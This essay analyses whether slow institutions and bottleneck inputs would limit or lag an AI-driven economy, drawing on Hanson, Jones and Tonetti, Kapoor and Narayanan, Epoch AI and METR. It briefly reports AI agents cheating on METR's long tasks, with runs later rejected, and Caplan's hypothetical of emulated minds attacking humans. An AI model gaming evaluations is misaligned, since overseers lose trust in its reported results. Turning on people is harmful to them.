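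Countries would be under great pressure to change their laws quickly. If a new industry doubled every month, a country that legalized it a year after its neighbor would start 12 doublings behind, with an industry about one four-thousandth the size of its neighbor's. Most other countries would probably copy the neighbor. But the same pressure would also work against useful rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the countries most willing to take risks with safety could pull ahead, and that more careful countries might then lower their standards to keep up.

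A legislature could shorten the 15-day notice period, but below a certain length the rule would no longer serve its purpose, which is to let outsiders find out about a meeting, read the papers and decide whether to attend. If the period were cut in proportion to the doubling time, it would be one day in an economy that doubled yearly and two hours in one that doubled monthly. A day might be enough for people who follow the subject closely, but two hours would be too short for outsiders.

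The delay before the vaccine meeting happened during an emergency, when officials were already trying to hurry, which suggests that procedures are hard to shorten. Still, the vaccine went from design to authorization in less than a year, when most earlier vaccines had taken many years. Regulators and companies can evidently go much faster when they badly want to, at least for one product at a time, but an economy that doubled every month would require that effort for everything at once.

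Rules that change too easily are also less useful. Someone building a factory needs to know that it will still be legal when it opens. If the rules changed every eight days, few people would risk a project that took a month. Hanson wants lawmakers to change rules quickly and then commit to keeping them, but a commenter on his post points out that this commitment eventually becomes another kind of inflexibility.

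Governments can avoid some of this by deciding what to do ahead of time. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing in advance on a trigger for emergency measures, such as the point when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. They also suggest postponing some decisions, for example by banning missions beyond the solar system until people have had time to consider who should own what the missions find. Both ideas require governments to foresee the problem. When governments don't, according to the 2008 blog post *Tempo of change*, their policies arrive after the situation they were made for has changed. The post compares such a government to an aircraft carrier in a narrow, winding strait that reaches the next bend before it has finished turning.

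### A society of fast workers

In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, the workers are brain emulations, or ems, and most think about a thousand times as fast as a person. The chapter *Variations* puts the common speed within a factor of four of that. The economy doubles every month, and in that time an em running at a thousand times human speed experiences a thousand months, or 83 years. To that em, the economy seems to grow by about 0.8 percent a year, well below today's rate.

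An em running at 250 times human speed, the bottom of Hanson's range, would experience 21 years per doubling, the same as people do now. At 4,000 times, the top of the range, it would experience 333 years. So at almost any speed in the range, growth would feel no faster to ems than it does to us.

Other changes would remove many of the biological and physical limits. Ems reproduce by copying, so there is no pregnancy or childhood to wait for, and one em can learn a job and then be copied thousands of times. Hanson expects ems to put up buildings quickly from standard units and replace those buildings sooner. Their institutions could speed up too, since a four-year term for ems at the usual speed would last 35 hours by our clocks. But he attributes the rapid growth mainly to factories making workers as quickly as they make other equipment, not to fast minds. He bases his doubling time partly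 on how long factories now take to produce their own mass in goods.

Travel and long-distance communication would seem slow even in Hanson's society of ems, or emulated human brains. Ems talking in virtual reality would notice delays longer than their reaction time. Humans react in about a tenth of a second, so an em a thousand times faster reacts in a ten-thousandth, during which light travels 30 kilometers. Because the signal also has to return, such ems have to be within about 15 kilometers of each other to talk normally. A ten-hour flight would feel to them like 14 months. Hanson therefore expects very local production and almost no space travel. As cities grew, signals would take longer to cross them, and typical ems might slow down a little to compensate.

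Nobody has built an em, so the scenario is only a thought experiment, but it does show that slow human institutions don't make every kind of society slow. Other fast-thinking AI systems could also have courts and governments that kept pace with growth, if they needed them. This would do little to help ordinary people, who in Hanson's account "hardly change". They can no longer earn wages, and they live on their investments like retired people. They get rich quickly but have little influence on how the world works.

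In a 2016 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that this would be dangerous if ems were psychologically like humans. They would live through years in a single human day, so even a small risk of conflict in each generation of ems would add up quickly. Suppose an em generation lasts 25 years by its own clock and has a 0.1 percent chance of attacking humans. At a thousand times human speed, a thousand such generations would pass in one human generation, and the chance of at least one attack would be

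1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

If the em era lasted only two years, as Hanson suggests it might, it would span 80 generations and the chance would be about 8 percent. Caplan expects the risk per generation to rise as ems developed a separate identity, which would make both estimates of the chance too low. Laws and shared property could lower the risk, and Hanson argues that humans might be as safe as retired people, whom we rarely rob or kill. But an agreement that kept the peace for a thousand em years would last only one human year.

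### Slow relative to whom?

Hutter (2012) points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that speeding up only people's surroundings has the same effect as slowing the people down. They may benefit from receiving more information before each decision, but they have less time to think about it.

So the same process can seem slow to one observer and normal to another. In the next table, output doubles every month and each process takes as long as it does now. The trial in the table follows its patients for a year.

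| Process | Human experience | Growth of output | Experience of an em at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night's sleep | 8 hours | 0.8% | 11 months |
| Public notice of a meeting | 15 days | 41% | 41 years |
| Wheat crop | 4 months | 16-fold | 333 years |
| Pregnancy | 9 months | 512-fold | 750 years |
| Drug trial | 1 year | 4,096-fold | 1,000 years |
| Term of office | 4 years | 48 doublings | 4,000 years |

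Wheat grows too slowly for harvests to keep up with an economy that doubled in months, but this would hardly matter to the people who eat it. The human population would not double every month, and ems (emulated human brains) don't eat. Farmers would need faster harvests only if another part of the economy started using grain, such as factories turning it into fuel.

Pregnancy would also feel no slower to parents than it does now, but they would have trouble planning because they couldn't know what kind of school or work their child would find. Employers who could copy a trained AI worker overnight would have a reason not to depend on human workers, because human generations would seem hopelessly slow to them, but parents would have no reason to hurry.

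A one-year drug trial would feel as long to a patient as it does today, but it would seem slow to AI researchers, who might design thousands more drugs before it ended. The delay could still harm patients, because someone with six months to live would die while far more possible cures than today were waiting to be tested. A year would be quick enough for a healthy person deciding whether to take a pill for the next thirty years.

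Courts that take a year to decide a case would be too slow for disputes between fast-growing companies. By the time a judge ruled on which company owned a design, the market might be four thousand times as large and the design worthless, so the company that had copied it would have won regardless of the ruling. Companies would probably turn to private arbitration by AI. Families could keep human judges, because two sisters disputing an inheritance could wait a year without much more harm than such a delay does now, as long as someone invested the money for them.

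A night's sleep is a long delay only by the standards of much faster minds. A person supervising a team of ems would wake up each morning to 11 months of their work. Hutter suggests that slow observers could record a fast society and study it in slow motion, but they would keep falling further behind. After a year of watching at a comfortable speed, they would have got through less than nine hours of the recording.

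If elections stayed four years apart, voters would lose much of their power over a government that used fast AI systems, because it could do far more between votes. With yearly doublings, the economy would be 16 times as large by the next election. With monthly doublings, a government could remake most of what it controlled before voters had a chance to remove it.

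## Can slow social change keep the economy from speeding up?

If courts and elections kept their present pace, they would fall far behind an economy that doubled every month, but they might also prevent such an economy from appearing. If growth depends on approving new factories, retraining workers and reorganizing firms, it can't happen much faster than they do. The ratio between growth and social change could then be stable because social change limits growth, not because growth speeds up social change, as people usually assume. Both explanations fit the same historical ratios but lead to very different forecasts.

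### One slow input

Suppose that output Y depends on two inputs. A could be the work that machines do, and B the work that only people can do:

Y = 1 / (½/A + ½/B)

The two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. If B stays at 1 while A (machine work) grows without limit, the term ½/A shrinks to zero and output approaches 1/½ = 2, twice its starting level.

In the next table, A doubles every month and B doubles every 21 years, like today's world economy.

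| Months | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.003 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.008 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.017 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1.034 | 2.07 |
| 24 | 17 million | 1.068 | 2.14 |

Output doubles within six months, which would feel explosive to anyone living through it. In the second year, output grows by 3.4 percent, the same as B.

The result depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is ½ in this example. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 1 or above, output grows without limit if either input does.

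Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula. If s is the share of the economy's income that now pays for the input that becomes unlimited, and nothing else changes, then output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy. Labor earns about two-thirds, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. The last row of the table covers nearly the whole economy.

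| What becomes unlimited | Share of income | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly all work | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, unlimited cognitive work raises output by 19 percent, or about a quarter of a doubling. The world economy now grows that much in a little over five years.

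The formula holds the other inputs fixed, so it leaves out the gains from workers moving between inputs, which could be large. In the two-input example, people who used to help produce A could produce B instead once A cost nothing. If half of all workers had been producing A and they all moved, B would double and output would rise fourfold instead of twofold. Retraining accountants as electricians takes time, so how soon the second doubling arrived would depend on how fast workers could retrain.

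### What doubling every month would require

Output in the example can never be more than twice B. If output doubled every month for a year, it would grow 4,096-fold, so B would have to grow at least 2,048-fold, which takes 11 doublings. So an economy that doubled every month must already have sped up whatever it depended on, or stopped depending on it.

This gives us no reason to expect an economy that doubles every month. Someone who believes that planning permission will always take two years, and that growth will always need it, should doubt that the economy will ever grow that fast. But they can't consistently assume monthly doublings and then describe an economy in which half the factories are waiting for permits.

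We also can't infer anything from fast growth about processes that growth doesn't need. Hanson's society of brain emulations, for example, doesn't need faster pregnancies. Marriage customs, inheritance disputes and the school year could stay as slow as they are now. Parliaments could too, if companies had another way to settle disputes and enforce contracts. Even if we were certain that growth would be very fast, we would know little about most of private life.

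How much a slow process limits growth depends largely on how often growth needs it. If a country has to legalize driverless trucks once, a parliament that takes two years delays the trucks by two years but has no further effect on how fast they spread. If every doubling of output needs a new round of approvals that takes two months, and nobody can apply for the next round until the last one is finished, output can't double in less than two months. If companies could apply early, so that the rounds overlapped, output could double faster than that.

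Slow government also doesn't always slow growth. Where the law allows whatever it doesn't mention, a new industry can operate unregulated for the ten years a parliament takes to regulate it. But where a company needs permission before it can start, as with new medicines, a slow government keeps it from starting.

Causing harm takes fewer inputs than producing growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that if production is a chain, breaking a single link can be very costly. A factory needs power, staff, parts and customers, but an attacker can stop it just by cutting off the power. A slow input could therefore delay the benefits of AI for decades without delaying the damage.

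### Fifty years of faster computers

One input can improve much faster than everything else while the economy keeps growing at its usual rate, as happened with computing. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, according to Jones, as summarized on the blog Conversable Economist. That is about 27 doublings in a little over fifty years, or one every two years. Over the same period, American income per person kept growing by about 2 percent a year, as it had since 1870, and doubled about one and a half times.

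Economic growth has not sped up in proportion to computing. Someone who in 1970 had correctly predicted the next fifty years of progress in computer chips, and assumed that the economy would keep pace, would have greatly overestimated economic growth.

The share of income that pays for computers helps explain why. Jones and Tonetti report that in American private business it rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The quantity of computing grew rapidly, but its price fell even faster. We would expect this if computers can't easily replace other inputs, because each extra unit of computing is then worth much less than the one before.

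But poor substitution alone would have made the share fall much further. In the two-input example, A's share of income is proportional to Y/A. Jones and Tonetti put the growth in transistors on a chip at 50 million-fold. If A grew that much while output grew only several-fold, A's share would fall to almost nothing. The actual share stayed near 3 or 4 percent because people kept finding new work for computers. This moved tasks from B to A, and each move required someone to write a program, reorganize an office or teach the staff.

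This test is limited, because nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown without computers. Jones's history is compatible with the idea that electricity, antibiotics and the internet were all needed just to keep growth at 2 percent. Also, for most of the fifty years, computers could do only tasks that people could spell out in advance, which left a very large B. AI that could do most of what people do would be a different kind of input.

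It's also unclear how much of the slow part was social. The obvious reason faster chips didn't produce more houses is that chips can't do the physical work of building. Slow managers and old habits probably reduced output too, but aggregate figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Jones and Tonetti's projections

Jones and Tonetti turn this reasoning into a forecast. In their model, production consists of many tasks, each done by a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another (σ = 0.3). Machines improve faster than people do, so they gradually take over more tasks. Output also funds research, which improves machines further. Since research uses the same tasks as everything else, automating production automates research too.

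To set the numbers, they needed the share of tasks that machines did at different dates, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far businesses had automated them. For private business as a whole, the estimated share was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Combining these shares with official statistics, they found that machines had improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. In the computer industry the gap was 9.5 points.

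They also estimated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking over any new tasks, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. Better machines help little when confined to the same tasks, which fits the history of computing.

Jones and Tonetti then projected growth under two assumptions. In the first projection, they assumed that AI continues past trends and used the figures for private business. In the second, they assumed that machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry.

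| | Growth in income per person | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI continues past patterns, start | 2.0% | 35 years |
| AI continues past patterns, 2075 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| All machines improve like computers, start | 4.2% | 17 years |
| All machines improve like computers, 2030 | 6.1% | 12 years |
| All machines improve like computers, 2040 | 9.6% | 7.6 years |

On the slower path, people in 2060 are only 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. On the faster path, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Jones and Tonetti regard the two paths as extremes and expect something in between.

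The slower path still speeds up a great deal in the end. The strength of the feedback from output to research and back to output is a number they call Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1 and population grows at a rate n, growth in income per person settles at

Φ·n / (1 − Φ)

The model uses a Φ of 0.95 for private business and an n of 1 percent, so growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year, a doubling time of four years. Growth rises so slowly that by 2075 it has barely begun to approach that rate. With a Φ of 0.90, growth would settle at 9 percent instead, and with 1.05 it would accelerate without limit. Long-run growth in this model therefore depends on differences in Φ that are far too small for anyone to measure.

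### How much depends on the assumptions?

Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula that links Φ to the data:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1−σ)) / g

Here h is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth rate of total output. With h at 0.5 percent, x at 1.7 percent, g at 3 percent and σ at 0.3, Φ is close to 1. If σ were 0.5 and nothing else changed, Φ would be 1.3, and growth would eventually explode even if AI only continued past patterns.

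A σ of 0.5 is plausible. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.4 to 0.7 for substitution between capital and labor, and a literature survey with an estimate of 0.3. They argue that these figures are upper limits for σ because they include the effect of moving tasks from people to machines. This is a reasonable argument for a low σ, but it doesn't establish the exact value.

The ChatGPT estimates of the pace of automation matter just as much. When Jones and Tonetti halved that pace, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people in private business fell from 3.6 points to 0.1. They call the measurement "heroic", and nobody has yet checked it against an independent count of tasks.

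Other critics think the structure of the model is wrong for AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that a growth economist ten years ago would have recognized all its basic parts. In the model, new ideas improve every task by a fixed rule, but companies could aim their research at the tasks that hold back the rest. They would have good reason to, because after a year of monthly doublings in the two-input example, input B receives 99.97 percent of all income, and anyone who found a substitute for it would become very rich.

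This objection is stronger for some bottlenecks than for others. A company can sell a robot electrician, but it can't sell faster constitutional change, and someone who worked out how to halve the length of court cases would collect very little of the benefit. Research aimed at bottlenecks would therefore tend to remove the commercial ones and leave the political ones, so over time slow social change would account for more of what still limited growth.

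Coey also objects that the model has no digital workers whose number could grow with investment, and that it treats all research alike, giving no special role to AI that improves AI. AI might also change the research process itself, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, which would make parameters from the last forty years out of date. Coey quotes the economists' saying that "it takes a model to beat a model", but offers no alternative forecast.

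Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. At 30 percent, the economy would double in 2.6 years, compared with 7.6 years on the faster of Jones and Tonetti's paths. Both sides accept that output depends on its scarcest inputs, but they disagree about how long AI will take to deal with the last of them.

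Jones and Tonetti's examples of those last tasks are helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. Apart from the negotiation, these have little to do with laws, customs or organizations. Their model is a good argument that something slow could hold growth back for decades, but it isn't evidence that social change would be what holds it back.

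### Do people and organizations set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the social argument directly in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The essay separates the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slow process by which people and organizations learn to use them. Its main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little by replacing one large steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, with a new layout and new ways of organizing the workers, which took decades.

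Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) update this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects on society more than progress in AI will.

Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the limits as permanent. When someone predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, a common reply is that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but think the discussion should then turn to whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing, or whether regulators could organize their work differently. They have founded a research organization, STABL, to study such questions. On this view, the speed of social change is partly a choice, so a forecast that extends past adoption lags could turn out wrong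 because people read it and acted on it.

Existing organizations also don't have to change for the economy to change. Even if only new companies ever learned to use AI well, half of today's listed companies would be gone within about a decade, and probably sooner if the newcomers were much more productive. So in competitive industries, organizational inertia seems likely to delay change by ten or twenty years. That is long compared with a monthly doubling, but short compared with the century the first spinning machines took to spread. Governments, schools and courts rarely disappear this way, so they could cause much longer delays.

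Kapoor and colleagues' second argument is about AI itself. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. The team calls these first results and plans to repeat the tests with better models.

The two arguments would fail in different circumstances. If AI became good at open-ended work, the second argument would fail, but the first would be unaffected because hospitals, for example, would still have to decide how to use it.

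### The case for explosive growth

Writers who expect explosive growth usually assume that AI could eventually do nearly all the work. In that case no slow input remains, and the elasticity of substitution hardly matters. Jones and Tonetti reach the same result in the version of their model where machines take over every task.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that people could save output and use it to build an AI workforce. They also argue that automating many tasks within a few years would cause a burst of growth, even if growth later slowed.

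"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" reviews nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want. It argues that most of them are probably not decisive. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but that high confidence isn't warranted, partly because it's unclear how strongly governments would respond or how serious physical bottlenecks would be.

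Regulation is the most important way slow social change could hold back the economy. A government could stop explosive growth by banning AI workers, and it wouldn't need to act quickly if the ban was already in place. But it would have to keep the ban while other countries grew. If output doubled every 21 years in the country with the ban and every two and a half years in a rival, the rival's economy would grow about tenfold relative to the country's over a decade. Slow growth would be stable only if every country able to grow fast chose not to.

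*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, combines three parts. The first relates progress in AI to the amount of computing used to develop and run it. The second relates that progress to the share of tasks AI can do. The third is a growth model in which people decide how much to invest and investing very quickly costs extra. The parts form a loop, because automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for more computing, and more computing allows more automation.

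*GATE* therefore addresses one of Coey's complaints, since it tracks AI separately from technology in general. The extra cost of rapid investment also captures some of the difficulty of building power stations and chip factories quickly. But none of the three parts represents the time a hospital needs to reorganize or a parliament needs to agree. Users can change the assumptions in an online version, so someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view could slow automation down by hand. The model would then show the consequences of slow social change, but it can't predict how slow the change would be.

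The dispute is about whether AI can deal with the slow inputs before they stop growth, and settling it requires evidence about particular inputs. For example, a forecaster who thinks construction is the main bottleneck should look at robots, while one who thinks it is regulation should look at how long approvals take and whether that is changing.

### How fast is AI moving compared with the economy?

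The best-known measure of AI's speed comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. It pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls the system's 50 percent time horizon. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though it usually finishes them much sooner.

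METR (2026) found that this horizon had doubled about every 197 days since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a faster doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. The next table compares these with slower processes.

| Process | Doubling time | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can do, since 2023 | 129 days | 59 |
| Length of tasks AI can do, since 2019 | 197 days | 39 |
| Computing power since the early 1970s | 2 years | 10 |
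| World output | 21 years | 1 |
| US income per person | 35 years | 0.6 |

In a typical recent year, the length of tasks AI could do doubled almost three times, while world output grew by about a twentieth of a doubling.

These rates measure different things, and a task twice as long isn't necessarily worth twice as much. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, because they come with clear instructions and a computer can score them. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and it warns that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could do everyone's job.

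The measure is also close to its upper limit. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, was "at least" 16 hours. Metavert's table has no published estimates for newer models. Some of the apparent progress on long tasks also came from cheating. Metavert notes that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that had first counted as successes.

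AI is also doing more of the research that improves AI. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). In February the figure was below 1 percent. The company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories, then had Claude study how staff did them and judge how much AI contributed (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). More than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it entirely on its own.

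METR's staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out whether this had sped up progress. They estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times, and other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

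The bottleneck arithmetic applies to research too. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time, and the rest took as long as before, the research as a whole would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. METR's central estimates imply that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If both sets of figures are roughly right, AI must also have sped up the work that people still lead. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

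An AI company is an unusually favorable place for this because its staff know the tools well, its product is software, and it can change its own methods without asking a regulator. AI progress had already sped up once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI abilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

Nothing comparable has happened to output. The IMF expects growth of 2.3 percent in the United States in 2026 and 3.1 percent in the world, both ordinary rates. This is consistent with ChatGPT's quick arrival in nearly every country, because countries often start using a technology long before they use it heavily.

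### Why the gap is weak evidence so far

The pace of AI progress roughly doubled at least once while world economic growth stayed near 3 percent. This rules out the view that the economy speeds up as soon as AI does and by about the same factor.

It also counts against the faster of Jones and Tonetti's paths, at least if we read the dates literally. On that path, income per person was already growing by 4.2 percent a year at the start of the simulation, around 2020. The American economy is growing about half that fast in 2026, even before subtracting population growth.

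But the gap is much weaker evidence about whether slow inputs will keep limiting growth, because people who expect permanent bottlenecks and people who expect an explosion in the 2030s both predict fast AI progress and slow output growth in 2026. An explosion could follow slow growth because most of the gain comes when the last inputs are replaced. With a σ of 0.3, replacing half of today's inputs with unlimited machine work raises output by only 35 percent. Replacing 95 percent raises it 3.6-fold, replacing 99 percent raises it about sevenfold, and the limit disappears only when every input is replaced.

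Jones and Tonetti ran their slower projection once with machines eventually doing every task and once with 3 percent of tasks always left to people. Growth eventually explodes in the first case and falls back to a low rate in the second, but the two paths look identical for the first 75 years.

To put rough numbers on this, suppose that the bottleneck view gives a 99 percent chance of ordinary growth in 2026, and the explosive view gives a 95 percent chance. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now give the bottleneck view a probability of

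0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) = 51%

Better evidence would come from places where AI already does nearly all the tasks it could do. If output there rises only a little and people spend the rest of their time waiting for approvals, meetings or customers, that would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor's account. If the approvals and meetings also start to shrink, that would weaken it somewhat. Growth figures will become more useful around 2030, when income per person grows by about 6 percent a year on the faster of Jones and Tonetti's paths and still by only about 2 percent on the slower one.
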